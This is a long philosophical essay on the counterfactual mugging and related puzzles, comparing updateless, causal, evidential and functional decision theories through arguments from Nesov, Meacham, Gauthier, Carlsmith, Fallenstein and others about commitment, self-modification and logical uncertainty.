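Nesov tried to persuade a sceptic that gains in other possible worlds count. He imagined history splitting into two equally likely branches, with agent A developing in one and agent B in the other. Suppose, for illustration, that A can produce either one unit of what A values or two units of what B values, and B can produce either one unit of what B values or two of what A values. Judged from before the split, each can expect half a unit of what it values if both serve their own values, and a whole unit if each serves the other's. Nesov concluded that the agents should in effect trade with each other,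 provided each can tell whether the other would keep to the deal, and that anyone who would pay Omega should accept this too.

The sceptic, another LessWrong reader, was willing to commit in advance to paying Omega but saw nothing to gain in Nesov's trade. He objected that whatever A made for B would be in the wrong branch, where B couldn't use it. He then made the stronger claim that A can't produce anything of value to B, because B doesn't exist in A's world.

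Nesov answered that people often care about worlds they are absent from. You wouldn't accept a penny a day for life if it meant everyone else would be tortured forever after your death. The sceptic resisted at first, then decided that he had been confusing utility with the things that produce it. Utility measures how good things are by someone's standards, and a measure isn't located anywhere. He accepted the argument "so far", but had a vague feeling that Nesov had applied it where its premise didn't hold.

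That feeling was justified. Nesov's example shows that B's values can apply to a world B is absent from. But the people tortured after your death would be in the actual future, whereas all A gets from the trade is some events in B's branch, which didn't happen. The example doesn't remove that reason for ignoring them. Nesov more or less allowed for this, since he told the sceptic that someone who puts no value on events in counterfactual worlds would reject the argument at an earlier step.

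Most people would pay a penny to save their families from dying if some distant digit of pi is even, and another penny to save them if it is odd. One of these possibilities is logically impossible, but people don't know which, so ordinary caution under uncertainty explains both payments. The payments therefore don't show that people care about an impossible world. Better evidence would be someone who calculated the digit, found it was odd, and still paid the penny to protect against its being even, but few people would do that.

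### Paying because it is right

Tyrrell McAllister asked what a UDT agent could be thinking when it hands over the money, and suggested three answers. It might regard all possible worlds as equally real. It might think that only one world is actual but still care about the merely possible ones, by an amount that never changes. Or it might care only about the actual world, and in that world only about whether its act is right, meaning the one that maximises an evaluating function its builders installed.

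McAllister was interested in the last of these, which makes the agent a kind of deontologist that does its duty and doesn't mind about the consequences. Its evaluating function includes heads only as a step in a calculation. The agent can believe that the heads world is impossible and take no pleasure in the thought of $10,000 there, and it is still content because it did the right thing.

He then imagined a "true" counterfactual mugging, in which Omega asks for utility instead of dollars, so that the agent has to give up something it really cares about. The deontological agent can't give up utility this way. It wants only to do the right act, and complying is the right act, so it ends up with the most utility it could have had, whatever Omega takes.

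This makes it easier to imagine being an agent that pays. McAllister offered it only as a way to picture UDT agents, not as a discovery about what they want, and he later restricted it to utility functions that separate into probabilities and per-world utilities. It is a weak argument for paying, because one could equally describe the CDT agent as a deontologist with a different evaluating function, and that agent would be just as content to refuse Omega. An agent's builder has a good reason to install the function that favors paying, because the builder chooses before the coin lands. Someone with ordinary wants who already has the $100 in hand has no such function to obey, and would be asking whether to adopt one.

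An agent need not be a deontologist for the "true" mugging to be impossible. If U covers the whole list of worlds, paying lowers the tails term but raises U, so an agent that maximises U gives up nothing overall. Omega can ask only for a loss in one world, and whether this is a loss to the agent depends on whether the other worlds count.

### Caring a little

So far the heads world has counted in full or not at all. Dai has raised the possibility of something in between, an agent that cares less about worlds it has ruled out but isn't completely indifferent to them. Let *w* be the weight that an agent on tails gives to a gain on heads, as a fraction of the weight it gives to the same gain on tails. With a fair coin and a reliable Omega, it pays when

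*w* · *b* > *c*

where *b* is the prize and *c* is the cost. Setting *w* to 0 gives the CDT agent's answer, and setting it to 1 gives the UDT agent's.

| Prize on heads | Cost on tails | The agent pays if *w* is above |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | $100 | 0.01 |
| $1,000 | $100 | 0.10 |
| $200 | $100 | 0.50 |
| $101 | $100 | 0.99 |

In the usual version of the puzzle, an agent will therefore pay even if it gives the heads world just 2 percent of the concern it gives its own. The threshold is 1 percent, rising to 1.25 percent if Omega is right only 90 percent of the time. In Dai's version, where the prize is $101, an agent that discounts the heads world by even 2 percent will refuse.

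An inclination to pay in the usual case may therefore show only that people don't set *w* to zero. Their intuitions about the $101 case would be better evidence for UDT, which recommends paying in both cases. Someone who would pay when the counterfactual gain is $10,000 but not when it is $101 agrees with neither theory.

Dai also suggests that the weight might depend on what is at stake. An agent's utility function could have a self-regarding part that changes with the agent's observations and an other-regarding part that doesn't. This agent would pay Omega if the money on both sides of the coin belonged to a hospital, but would refuse if the money were its own. This fits how many people think about fairness and self-interest.

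Partial concern makes an agent's preferences inconsistent over time. Before the toss, an agent with a *w* of one half weights both sides of the coin equally and wants to be someone who pays when the prize is $101. After tails, it doesn't want to pay. Dai makes the same complaint about an agent that stops caring about anyone who hasn't shared its observations, and describes two ways for it to become consistent. It could freeze its values as they are now, so that later observations don't narrow them further, or it could decide that the narrowing was an error and rewind them. An agent that freezes its values after tails keeps its low *w* for this coin and refuses to pay, though it would pay on coins still to be tossed. An agent that rewinds its values to before the toss pays now, but if it keeps rewinding to before its first observation, it stops being selfish at all. Dai didn't know which was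 right, or whether people should keep the inconsistent values they have.

### Agents that might have existed

Armstrong (2017), in *Acausal trade*, applies concern for other possible worlds to an extreme case. Omega tells you that there was an even chance that you would never have been born and that someone with very different values that you consider stupid would have existed instead. Should you do something for that person's values because they would have done something for yours?

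Armstrong says no. He accepts that an agent which might one day meet Omega should turn itself into one that pays, because it profits from this on average, and he expects any reasonable agent to do so early. But an agent can't act before it exists, and from its first moment it knows that it won the toss that decided who would be born, so insurance against never existing "always arrives too late". He allows exceptions. If simulations of both possible agents had met beforehand, they could have struck a bargain, and an agent unsure whether it is one of those simulations might find it worthwhile to agree. A large network of agents might enforce such bargains. And if other possible worlds are real and the agent cares about them, it has ordinary reasons to trade with their inhabitants.

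Nesov's A and B are in this position. He argued that anyone considering the trade in advance would want to commit to it, but A developed only in one branch and B only in the other, so neither existed beforehand to consider it.

The moral view that only an act's effects on actual people matter might seem to support Armstrong. Hare (2007), in *Voices from another world*, argues that this view has absurd results when an act affects who will exist, because the act's moral status can then depend on whether someone performs it. Suppose a couple could have a child whose life would be miserable. If they don't, no actual child suffers, so on this view having the child would not have been wrong, even though it would be wrong if they did it. Hare's argument is a good reason to consider merely possible people when deciding whether to create them. It gives less support to paying Omega, because nothing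 the agent does after tails can bring the heads world into existence.

Armstrong's argument depends on counting as profit only what the agent can still gain given that it exists. A UDT agent with a wide enough prior would reply that this leaves out the world where the other person was born. That agent thinks the things it values are worth promoting there too, so it considers the deal as good as Omega's. Someone who pays Omega only because their earlier self would have wanted them to has to agree with Armstrong, since in this case there was no earlier self.

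## Does the value of having committed to pay give a reason to pay now?

An agent that cares only about the world it is in can still see, before the toss, that it would do better on average as someone who pays. Many people who think the agent should hand over the $100 rely on this, and not on any concern for worlds that didn't happen. Their argument has three premises:

1. Before the toss, any agent that knew about the deal would commit itself to paying if it could.
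2. A sound decision theory should lead an agent to follow its own best plan without a contract, a threat or any other outside device to hold it to the plan.
3. An agent that had no chance to make the plan should act as if it had made it.

If all of this is right, the agent should pay when it hears "tails". The argument needs the last premise because Nesov's agent first learns of the deal after the coin has landed.

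The claim about what agents would do before the toss is fairly safe. Paying when asked is worth $4,950 on average, and CDT, EDT and UDT agents all include that money in their calculations while heads is still possible. A CDT agent that Omega has already scanned is an exception, because it no longer expects a commitment to affect the prediction. The other two premises are much easier to doubt.

### Planning around a future refusal

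Suppose someone wants to watch one episode of a series and then go to bed, but after each episode will want to see the next. A myopic chooser starts watching, intending to stop after one, and is still watching at four in the morning. A sophisticated chooser foresees this and leaves the television off. A resolute chooser watches one episode and goes to bed because that was the plan. *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (McClennen 1990) discusses the economist Robert Strotz's contrast between myopic and sophisticated choice, and defends resolute choice as rational.

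A CDT agent can be a sophisticated chooser. If it hears of Omega's deal before the toss, it predicts that it would refuse to pay on tails, so it doesn't plan to pay and expects no prize on heads. If the coin lands tails, it refuses, as it predicted. It never abandons a plan, so it is consistent over time without paying.

But if someone offered it a binding contract to pay Omega, it would buy the contract at any price below $4,950. At $3,000, it would end up $7,000 ahead on heads and $3,100 down on tails, an average gain of $1,950. A resolute agent gains $4,950 on average without a contract.

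The philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes a similar point about a hitchhiker stranded in the desert. A driver who is very good at predicting people will take the hitchhiker to the city only if he expects the hitchhiker to pay him $10,000 there, although he can't enforce payment. The hitchhiker could give himself a reason to pay by rigging up a bomb that will blow off his own arm if he doesn't. Carlsmith asks why the hitchhiker shouldn't skip the bomb and learn to keep commitments.

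Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne think that needing such devices doesn't count against an agent's decision theory. In their example, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the one before, and offers them all to Eve within two minutes. The whole apple is worth one unit of utility to her, but if she accepts infinitely many pieces, she will be thrown out of Eden and lose ten units. One more piece never turns a finite number into an infinite one, so at each offer she does better to accept, whatever she does about the others. She takes every piece and ends up nine units worse off than if she had taken none. If she could bind herself to stop after a hundred pieces, she would. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne conclude that in some situations, rational agents who can't bind themselves are exploited.

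In *Binding and Its Consequences*, Meacham (2010) rejects this defence. Giving Eve a way to bind herself puts her in a different situation, and doing well there doesn't excuse doing badly in the original one. It would be unfair to blame her theory if no theory could keep her in Eden without binding, but some theories can.

This is a good argument for the second premise in cases where an agent suffers for not following the plan. Eve loses Eden, and the hitchhiker who won't pay dies in the desert. But in the counterfactual mugging, an agent that refuses to pay Omega on tails keeps its $100. To apply there, the premise has to cover plans that are good only on average and bad for the agent now carrying them out.

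McClennen's account of why a later self should keep an earlier self's resolution has the same limit. According to Piper, in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume II*, McClennen thinks of the earlier self as a controlling self and the later self as not completely independent of it. The later self has an incentive to comply when resolute choice is the best outcome for the agent's selves taken together. This fits the television case, where a night's sleep benefits the person who goes to bed. On tails, though, the later self bears the whole cost, and the earlier self got only a chance of $10,000 that didn't pay out. Whether the plan was good for both selves together depends on whether that chance still counts, which is what the CDT and UDT agents disagreed about.

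### Keeping an assurance that turned out badly

Suppose the agent had promised Omega, before the toss, that it would pay. The philosopher David Gauthier spent two decades defending the rationality of keeping such commitments, but under the test he arrived at, this agent seems free to break its promise.

*Assure and Threaten* (Gauthier 1994) begins with an example adapted from David Hume. One farmer's crops will be ready next week and his neighbor's a week later, and both would do better harvesting together. The neighbor will help only if he expects help in return. But the first farmer is about to retire to Florida, so once his own crops are in, he has nothing to gain by helping. He is a poor liar and his neighbor is a good judge of sincerity, so only a sincere assurance will work. He can't give one if he knows he will have sufficient reason to break it. So a farmer who always does what will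 be best for him from that moment on harvests alone and ends up worse off.

Gauthier concludes that we should judge ways of deliberating by how they affect one's life overall, including through the actions they make possible. A farmer whose way of deliberating lets him give the assurance, and who then keeps it, does better than one who can't give it. This seems to support paying Omega.

However, Gauthier doesn't want people to keep every assurance they give. Someone might promise unconditionally to meet an acquaintance tomorrow, and then remember that they need the time to prepare for an important interview. He proposes that it is rational to keep an assurance only if, when the time comes, you expect keeping it to leave you better off than if you had never given it. The farmer who has received help passes this test. So does a buyer who offers $100 for something the seller would have sold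 for $50, provided it is worth $100 to the buyer. After tails, an agent that keeps its promise to Omega is $100 worse off than if it had promised nothing, so by this test it may refuse.

Parfit (2001) shows why someone in Gauthier's position might want such a test. In his example, you live near a man who gets his way by threatening to set off a bomb. He can usually tell what you are disposed to do, so your best protection is to become someone who ignores threats. You manage this, but in a momentary lapse he still threatens to blow you both up unless you give him a coconut. On Gauthier's earlier view, ignoring him would be rational, even though you know it will kill you both, because you had good reason to expect the disposition to be best for you. Parfit reports that Gauthier gave up this view and came to hold that acting on a disposition is rational if you have reason to believe that acquiring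 it did make your life go better. An agent that has seen tails should pay on the earlier view but not on the later one.

David Lewis rejected this inference. In *Devil's Bargains*, in a dispute with Gauthier about nuclear deterrence, he held that it may be rational to commit yourself to irrational behavior. The reasons for making the commitment don't carry over to the act, which remains irrational. On this view, paying Omega is a mistake even if it can be sensible to turn yourself into someone who pays.

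### Acting on a plan nobody made

Nesov's agent has not even promised to pay. The lack of a promise hardly matters in Newcomb's problem, because an agent that takes one box learns that it was, in effect, committed all along. A reliable predictor foresaw the choice and filled the box. An agent that refuses to pay on tails likewise learns that it was never committed to paying, and it loses nothing by learning this.

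The usual answer is that the agent existed before Omega spoke. If it had thought about how to make decisions, it may already have settled on doing whatever it would have been good to commit to, including in deals it never imagined. This answer works only for an agent that has done such thinking, and hypothetical commitments become less appealing as they demand greater sacrifices. One participant in the debate imagined that Omega wanted the agent's hand cut off on tails, in return for saving its life on heads. Even someone who would have agreed to this in advance might wonder why they should lose a hand because of an agreement they never made.

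Meacham's own theory does without any earlier commitment. He calls it cohesive decision theory. A comprehensive strategy, in his terms, assigns an act to every decision problem, where a decision problem consists of the agent's current credences (its degrees of belief), its utilities and the acts open to it. The cohesive expected utility of a strategy CS is

CoEU(CS) = Σ *ic*(*w* : CS) · *iu*(*w*), summed over every possible world *w*

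Here *ic* stands for the agent's initial credences and *iu* for its initial utilities. The colon can stand for either evidential or causal dependence, so the theory has an evidential version and a causal one. The agent finds the strategy with the highest score and performs the act that this strategy assigns to its present situation. If Omega's prediction depends on the strategy, paying scores 4,950 and refusing scores zero, so the agent pays.

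This view is very close to UDT. In both, what the agent has learned affects which act it performs but not how the strategies rank. Meacham stresses that the view requires no willpower, foresight or previous resolution. McClennen also considers the possibility that an agent's choice should reflect what it would have resolved if it had thought about the matter.

Several people asked Meacham why an agent should do what seems reasonable by its initial credences when it has better ones now. He replies that if "reasonable" means maximising expected utility by current credences, the objection assumes its conclusion. If they are asking why anyone should believe his theory, he answers that it gives the intuitively right advice in more cases than its rivals.

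That relies heavily on intuitions about cases, and Meacham admits that some of them count against his theory. Consider an alcoholic who likes the atmosphere of the local bar but expects to start drinking if she goes there. Cohesive decision theory scores each strategy as if the agent were sure to stick to it, so it ranks going and not drinking highest and recommends that she go. In the mugging, the dispute is over whether an agent should stick to the best strategy, so an intuition that it should pay is hardly neutral evidence.

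### Would a theory choose itself?

There is a way to compare theories that relies less on intuition. In 1982 the philosopher Brian Skyrms pointed out that choosing a decision theory is itself a decision, to which one can apply a decision theory. A theory is self-recommending if it ranks its own use among the best options, and self-undermining if it does not. (Dai has asked whether an agent that could adopt any decision theory would keep the one it had, and Sylvester Kollin pointed out that this resembles the philosophers' question.)

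Meacham shows that both standard theories, EDT and CDT, can fail. When both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent, an EDT agent takes both and can expect $1,000, while an agent disposed to take one box whatever it sees can expect $1 million. Before seeing the boxes, the EDT agent would therefore prefer to have that disposition. CDT fails in the case of Satan's apple, where Eve is thrown out of Eden if she acts as a CDT agent would.

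Pettigrew (2023) argues in *On choosing how to choose* that no self-undermining theory, meaning one that forbids its own use, can be correct. If such a theory were correct, using it would be irrational, because whatever a correct theory forbids is irrational. But it can't be irrational for an ideal agent to use a theory whose verdicts are all correct.

Before the toss, CDT looks self-undermining in Omega's game, since by its own causal calculation a strategy of paying is worth $4,950 and its own strategy of refusing is worth nothing. But Pettigrew tests theories that treat risk or vague probabilities in unusual ways, on problems where the state of the world doesn't depend on what the agent chooses, so his results don't cover this case. When predictors are involved, an agent can be rewarded for using a theory whether or not its verdicts are correct. Carlsmith compares this to an Omega that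 gives millions to anyone who believes that Paris is in Ohio. Acquiring the belief might be worth it, but the belief would still be false.

Pettigrew (2025), in the lecture handout *Choosing from a point of view*, raises the worry that all theories may be self-undermining when states depend on acts. This includes UDT. If a predictor fined everyone who used UDT, whatever they chose, a UDT agent would do better to adopt a different theory.

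The result of the test also changes when the coin lands. On tails, a CDT agent asked to pick a theory for this one deal would pick CDT, which saves it $100. An agent already using UDT would pick UDT, because it still judges by its prior. Since each agent would pick the theory it already uses, self-recommendation doesn't settle what someone who has just heard "tails" should do.

### What a CDT agent would turn itself into

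Suppose a CDT agent can rewrite its own decision procedure on Monday. It will choose the procedure whose adoption has the best causal effects from Monday onwards, and that procedure is not UDT.

Suppose a causal decision theory (CDT) agent can rewrite its own decision procedure on Monday, before it faces Newcomb's problem. If the predictor will scan the agent on Tuesday, the rewrite can affect what goes into the opaque box, so the agent makes itself into one that will take only that box. If the predictor scanned the agent on Sunday, the rewrite can't change what is in the box, and the rewritten agent should take both boxes for the extra $1,000. The rewritten agent therefore chooses according to the date of the scan, even though the money and the accuracy of the prediction are the same in both cases. An updateless (UDT) agent takes only the opaque box in either case.

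The successor, which some writers call "son-of-CDT", cooperates in a Twin Prisoner's Dilemma with a copy made from it on Tuesday but defects against a copy made from its old code on Sunday. It pays Omega if the scan comes after the rewrite and the agent did not know on Monday how the coin would fall. It is updateless only about predictions that its own creation could affect, so it still pays in retro blackmail, where the blackmailer works from the original source code. Meacham makes the same point about binding in general. In Newcomb's problem, a CDT agent that can bind itself still takes both boxes and gets only $1,000 if the predictor acted before the agent was born.

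Critics object that CDT does well by its own standards only if the agent can rewrite itself, and that it then recommends treating predictions made before the rewrite differently from those made after it. A causal decision theorist can answer that this difference is justified, because the rewrite can affect only the later predictions. For people the date may rarely matter, since hardly anyone has modelled them closely enough for an old prediction to depend on which of these theories they follow.

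The successor that a CDT agent would choose to become helps show which muggings the argument from commitment covers. The agent has good reason to rewrite itself to pay on coins whose results it doesn't yet know. But if it first considers this just after hearing "tails", the rewrite with the best effects will pay on later coins and refuse on this one.

### Asking on both sides of the coin

Two LessWrong writers independently devised a variation in which a policy of paying leaves the agent better off whichever way the coin lands. In the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma, Omega tosses a coin and asks for $100 on either result. It then pays the agent $10,000 if it predicts that the agent would have paid on the other result.

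| Policy | Result on heads | Result on tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay on both | $9,900 | $9,900 | $9,900 |
| Pay on heads only | −$100 | $10,000 | $4,950 |
| Pay on tails only | $10,000 | −$100 | $4,950 |
| Refuse on both | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The game consists of two counterfactual muggings played at once. Omega asks for $100 on heads in one and on tails in the other. A policy of paying gains an average of $4,950 in each, for a total of $9,900. The game is a prisoner's dilemma between the agent and its counterfactual self, since each can give up $100 to get the other $10,000.

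A CDT agent refuses to pay on either side of the coin, because paying can't affect what Omega predicts about the other side, so it gets nothing. Agents that pay on both sides end up $9,900 richer than it does, and this time that is true whichever way the coin lands.

The people who devised the case took it to show that an agent should evaluate whole policies, including how they do in possibilities its observations have ruled out. A critic objected that the payment can be explained without accepting this conclusion. The same way of making decisions produces what the agent does on heads and what it would have done on tails, so paying makes it likely that the agent would also have paid if the coin had landed the other way, and Omega rewards that with real money. An agent can pay for this reason without caring about its counterfactual self.

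EDT's recommendations support the critic. Let *d* be how much more likely it is that the agent would have paid on the other side if it pays on this one than if it refuses. Paying is then worth 10,000*d* − 100 dollars more than refusing, so an EDT agent pays whenever *d* is above one percentage point. In the original mugging, the same agent refuses because the only prize is on the side it has ruled out.

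One of the case's inventors accepted this and suggested asking for $200 on tails instead, so that paying $100 on heads would no longer guarantee paying on tails. Such a small change would hardly weaken the link between the two choices. But if the two sides differed so much that *d* fell below one percentage point, the EDT agent would refuse on both sides and get nothing. An agent that chose a whole policy would pay on both and come out thousands of dollars ahead on each. This seems to be a reason to choose policies, at least when the best policy leaves the agent better off whatever it sees.

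The original mugging doesn't meet that condition. A CDT agent can no longer defend its refusal by claiming that possibilities it has ruled out are always irrelevant, but it can still object to losing $100 to raise an average. The two-sided game is no reply to that objection, because nobody in it has to accept a loss.

### Taking the box with the bomb

The philosopher William MacAskill devised a case in which following the best plan has a far worse result than losing $100. You must take one of two open boxes, Left or Right. Left contains a live bomb, and if you take it you will burn slowly to death. Right is safe but costs $100. A predictor who died long ago put the bomb in Left if she predicted that you would take Right, and put nothing there if she predicted that you would take Left. Her error rate is one in a trillion trillion. You have a happy life, you are the last person in the universe,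 and nobody will ever predict your actions again.

FDT recommends taking Left. If your policy is to take Left even when you see a bomb there, the predictor almost certainly foresaw this and put no bomb in the box, so you save $100 and run a one in a trillion trillion risk of burning to death. A policy of taking Right almost certainly costs you $100. Taking Left is therefore the better policy for anyone who values their life at less than $100 trillion trillion.

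MacAskill bases his objection on a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs: if you are certain what each option would bring, you should choose the one that brings the most. You can see the bomb, so you know that Left will kill you and Right will cost you $100. By this principle you should take Right, but FDT recommends Left. Schwarz, who refereed the paper on FDT, calls this sort of recommendation insane.

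Some defenders reply that if a trillion trillion people had the policy of taking Left, about one of them would burn and the rest would each save $100. But we have no reason to think these other people exist. Others point out that an agent disposed to take Left should be astonished to see a bomb. Before trusting its eyes and the stated error rate, it should consider that the predictor was careless, that someone is playing a trick, or that it has lost its mind. Each of these is far more likely than one in a trillion trillion. That is good advice for anyone actually in such a room, but it changes the example, in which you are sure of the facts.

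Carlsmith has a better reply to people who take one box in Newcomb's problem but accept Guaranteed Payoffs. Suppose the boxes are in an attic. You leave the $1,000 there, carry the opaque box downstairs and open it. You can still go back for the $1,000, and you now know what you would get if you did. Guaranteed Payoffs therefore requires you to go back. A good predictor would have foreseen this and left the opaque box empty. One-boxers who want the million therefore have to violate the principle by leaving the $1,000 behind, and can't cite it against FDT without further explanation.

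This leaves two-boxers free to use the principle, and it doesn't make taking Left any more attractive. Insisting that Left was the better policy doesn't help either. Even a CDT agent would commit to Left if it could do so before the prediction, since the risk of death is much smaller than the one people accept whenever they cross a road to save money. Because both sides agree about the policy, Bomb is a clean test of the second premise, that a sound theory should lead an agent to follow its own best plan. Most people who imagine themselves in front of the bomb think they should drop the plan. That counts for more than the common willingness to pay Omega, because $100 is little enough that someone might give it up out of mild doubt or a liking for consistency.

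### A theory of commitment

Perhaps it was a mistake to present updatelessness as an account of rational choice. One recent proposal is to call it "commitment theory" and treat it as a separate subject. Decision theory would study which choices are rational, and commitment theory would study which choices people should bind their future selves to make, rational or not. Since it is clearly good to be committed to whatever it would have been good to commit to, the proposal is to make one general commitment of this kind as early as possible and work out what it covers through later research.

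Someone who has made this commitment pays Omega out of loyalty to their past self. They needn't believe that the heads world exists, that they can influence the past, or that giving away $100 is rational. They act as FDT recommends in nearly every case, including Bomb, where they take Left after an hour of anguish. Whether anyone could actually do that is a question for psychology, but people do keep smaller commitments of this sort, such as getting up early because they decided to the night before, even when they don't feel like it in the morning.

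The proposal accepts Lewis's view that a good commitment doesn't make the later act rational, but tries to show that this doesn't matter. That may be right for people who committed in time, but the proposal gives someone who first thinks about this after hearing "tails" no reason to pay. They can commit to paying in future, but they have no earlier commitment to be loyal to. The person who proposed it doesn't prefer it, and thinks that questions about other realities and changing the past eventually come back.

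Carlsmith also suspects that much of the dispute is about words. As he sees it, everyone agrees that it is better to be the kind of person who pays the driver in the city, and that you should commit to paying if you can. What remains is whether to call the payment rational, or an irrational act that follows from a disposition it was rational to have. He rejects CDT, mainly because it recommends defecting against an exact copy of oneself, and he doesn't think that breaking Guaranteed Payoffs is a decisive objection to a theory. He is drawn to following the policy you would have wanted to commit to, but finds it very unclear from which earlier standpoint one should judge the policy. (Few people would want to be bound by what they believed as children.)

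He thinks the conflict is more than verbal, though. In one of his examples, aliens will invade unless they predict that you would respond by pressing a button that destroys the world. They predict that you wouldn't, so they invade. It would have been good to be someone who presses the button, but pressing it now would only kill everyone. Governments with nuclear weapons face a similar choice, and even if they agreed on what to call each option, they would still have to decide whether to fire.

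## How much of what it knows should the agent set aside?

Under UDT, an agent follows the policy that looks best by its prior, but the theory doesn't specify a prior. If the prior includes the news that the coin fell tails, heads has a probability of zero, and the agent can follow UDT and still refuse to pay Omega. To reach UDT's usual answer, which is to pay, the agent needs a prior that leaves this news out. For an ordinary coin, it can use whatever it believed before the toss, but finding a suitable prior is harder for other coins.

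| Omega's coin | When the agent last didn't know the result | The other result |
|---|---|---|
| Tossed this morning | At breakfast | Could have happened |
| Tossed a million years ago, with a green sky if it had landed heads | Never | Could have happened |
| Whether a distant digit of pi is odd or even | Before working out the digit | Impossible |

If the coin was tossed this morning, the agent can use its beliefs from before the toss as the prior. By those beliefs, a policy of paying has an expected value of $4,950. UDT agents pay, and so does anyone who thinks people should keep to the plans they would have made beforehand.

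### A coin older than the agent

Now suppose the coin toss took place a million years ago, and heads would have made the sky green ever since. Had the sky been green, Omega would have given $10,000 to anyone it predicted would hand over $100 under a blue sky. The sky is blue, and Omega asks for $100. Refusing is better by the beliefs the agent held yesterday, or at age five, because it has always known that the sky is blue. A UDT agent pays only if its prior leaves out everything it has ever seen.

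In 2010 the decision theorist Benja Fallenstein argued for refusing to pay Omega. Fallenstein thought at the time that the only reason to pay was that you would have wanted to turn yourself into someone who pays, and nobody who grew up under a blue sky ever had a reason to do that for this coin. By 2014 Fallenstein had come to favor paying.

The change came partly from thinking about people who don't exist. If the sky had turned green, the blue-sky version of you would have been only a mathematical possibility, a mind's program that nobody ever ran. Omega could still have worked out what that program would do, without running it, and handed out real money accordingly. If the program reasons "I am conscious, so I exist, so the sky must be blue" and refuses to pay, people under the green sky lose $10,000. You reason as the program does, so you can't refuse while it pays. Fallenstein concluded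 that you should pay, but didn't think you should doubt the color of the sky or feel happy about money that nobody received.

Fallenstein also came to think that updating goes badly wrong when a choice affects whether the agent is there to make it. Suppose you wake up in 2100 and Omega hands you a button that will hurt you if you press it and do nothing else. Omega explains that either humanity is flourishing and it predicted that you would press, or humanity has died out and it predicted that you wouldn't. In any other case, you would have woken up without a button. For illustration, say humanity's survival is worth 1,000 and the injury is worth −1, the odds of survival are even, and Omega's predictions are wrong 1 percent of the time.

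| | Value after updating on having the button | Value by the prior |
|---|---|---|
| Press | 989 | 499.5 |
| Don't press | 10 | 500 |

An agent that updates and treats its choice as evidence presses the button, as though hurting itself could save humanity. According to its prior, pressing would only injure it. This is a good argument against combining updating with evidential reasoning, but not against updating by itself. A CDT agent also updates, and it leaves the button alone because it knows pressing can't cause humanity to survive.

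DiGiovanni, in *Against dynamic consistency*, gives a reason to return to Fallenstein's earlier view. Following the philosopher Brian Hedden, he treats a person at different times as different decision-makers, none of whom has to carry out another's plans. He accepts that your earlier self might have gained by convincing itself that updatelessness is rational. But people also use updatelessness to defend conclusions about cases, such as the green sky, where no earlier self would have wanted to bind the later one. Anyone who pays on this morning's coin only out of loyalty to an earlier plan should therefore refuse in the green sky case. To pay, they would have to care for its own sake about what happens under the green sky.

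### A coin that could not have landed otherwise

Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* soon replaced the coin with a digit of pi. Omega looks up the 10,000th decimal digit, which is 8, and asks the agent for $100 because the digit is even. If the digit had been odd, Omega would have paid $10,000, provided the agent would have paid on an even one. Odd and even seem equally likely to someone who hasn't worked out the digit, and a UDT agent with that prior pays. But it is logically impossible for the 10,000th digit to be odd.

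Nesov thought it didn't matter whether Omega used a coin or a digit of pi. To find out what an agent would do if a coin had landed the other way, Omega can change the part of the agent's program that records the result and run the rest. It can do the same with the part that computes the digit. A reader asked whether Nesov would still pay if Omega used the number 0 instead of a digit of pi, and how Omega could work out what someone would do if 0 were odd. Nesov replied that such a belief affects so much of a mind that changing it would be far harder, but he still thought the idea made sense.

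The reader concluded that the question has no objective answer, since the result depends on how Omega performs the surgery. The question of what the agent would do if someone *told* it that the digit was odd does have a definite answer, because Omega only has to run the agent's program on that input. The reader also noticed that an agent facing Nesov's surgery can't tell whether it is the original or the altered copy. It should therefore doubt its own calculation, which gives it an ordinary reason to pay.

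Slepnev's argument for paying in *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* (2012) doesn't depend on surgery. He imagines a program that has to write its own successor. The successor will face Omega's deal about the millionth digit of pi and will have time to compute the digit, but the first program doesn't. The first program only has to decide whether the successor pays. Having it pay amounts to a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even, so the first program should write a successor that pays even when the successor can prove that the digit is even. Slepnev found this startling because it seemed to mean that an agent should keep a fixed "logical prior" forever and accept bargains that help copies of itself in worlds where two and two make five.

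His argument supports a narrower claim, that the agent should pay when a logical coin depends on a digit it didn't know when it could have committed itself. A program that doesn't know the millionth digit is in the same position as someone at breakfast who doesn't know how today's coin will land. But a program that already knew that two and two make four would turn down a bet on their making five. If the agent already knew the digit when it could have committed itself, the logical coin is like the example of the green sky.

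An agent that sets arithmetic aside also has to decide how much to set aside. Demski points out in *Two Types of Updatelessness* that it should forget enough to pay Omega, but not so much that it no longer understands the deal and acts at random. He asks how many primality tests the agent may use if the bet is on whether some large number is prime. The answer can change whether the agent should pay. Suppose Omega picks a hundred-digit number at random and offers the usual sums, with the prize if the number is prime. Paying is the better policy only if the chance of a prime is above 1 in 101.

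| What the agent takes into account | Chance that the number is prime | Better policy |
|---|---|---|
| It has a hundred digits | About 1 in 230 | Refuse |
| It is also odd | About 1 in 115 | Refuse |
| It is also not divisible by 3 | About 1 in 77 | Pay |
| A full test shows it is not prime | 0 | Refuse |

How Omega chose the question also matters. If Omega searches for complicated falsehoods and attaches the prize to them, an agent whose policy is to pay loses every time, however uncertain each statement looks.

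Some priors can't have the required uncertainty about pi. *A failed attempt at updatelessness using universal inductors* considers a powerful prior that favors strings of digits with short descriptions. A short program can print the digits of pi forever, but a string that matches pi for a long time and then departs from it takes longer to describe. The prior therefore assigns high probability to the correct distant digits even before it is updated on any mathematics.

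### Using calculations but not observations

One compromise is to set aside observations but use the results of calculations. The agent compares policies by a prior over possible worlds, and revises that prior only when it calculates something. It pays when the mugging depends on this morning's coin or the color of the sky, but not when it depends on a digit the agent has computed. Such an agent never has a reason to avoid thinking, and it still takes one box in Newcomb's problem. The person who proposed this admitted that the agent does badly in logical muggings but expected them to be rare.

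Martín Soto, who has worked with Demski on updateless reasoning about logic, objects that no sharp line separates logical from empirical information. He cites the philosopher W. V. Quine, who argued that truths of logic and truths of fact form a single web of belief. The proposer answered that the line is clear enough for an agent with a given prior and a given channel for its observations, since anything it calculates internally counts as logical information. But this makes the agent's decision depend on how it learned a fact. It pays if it reads in a printed table that the digit is even, because that is an observation, but refuses if it works out the same digit itself.

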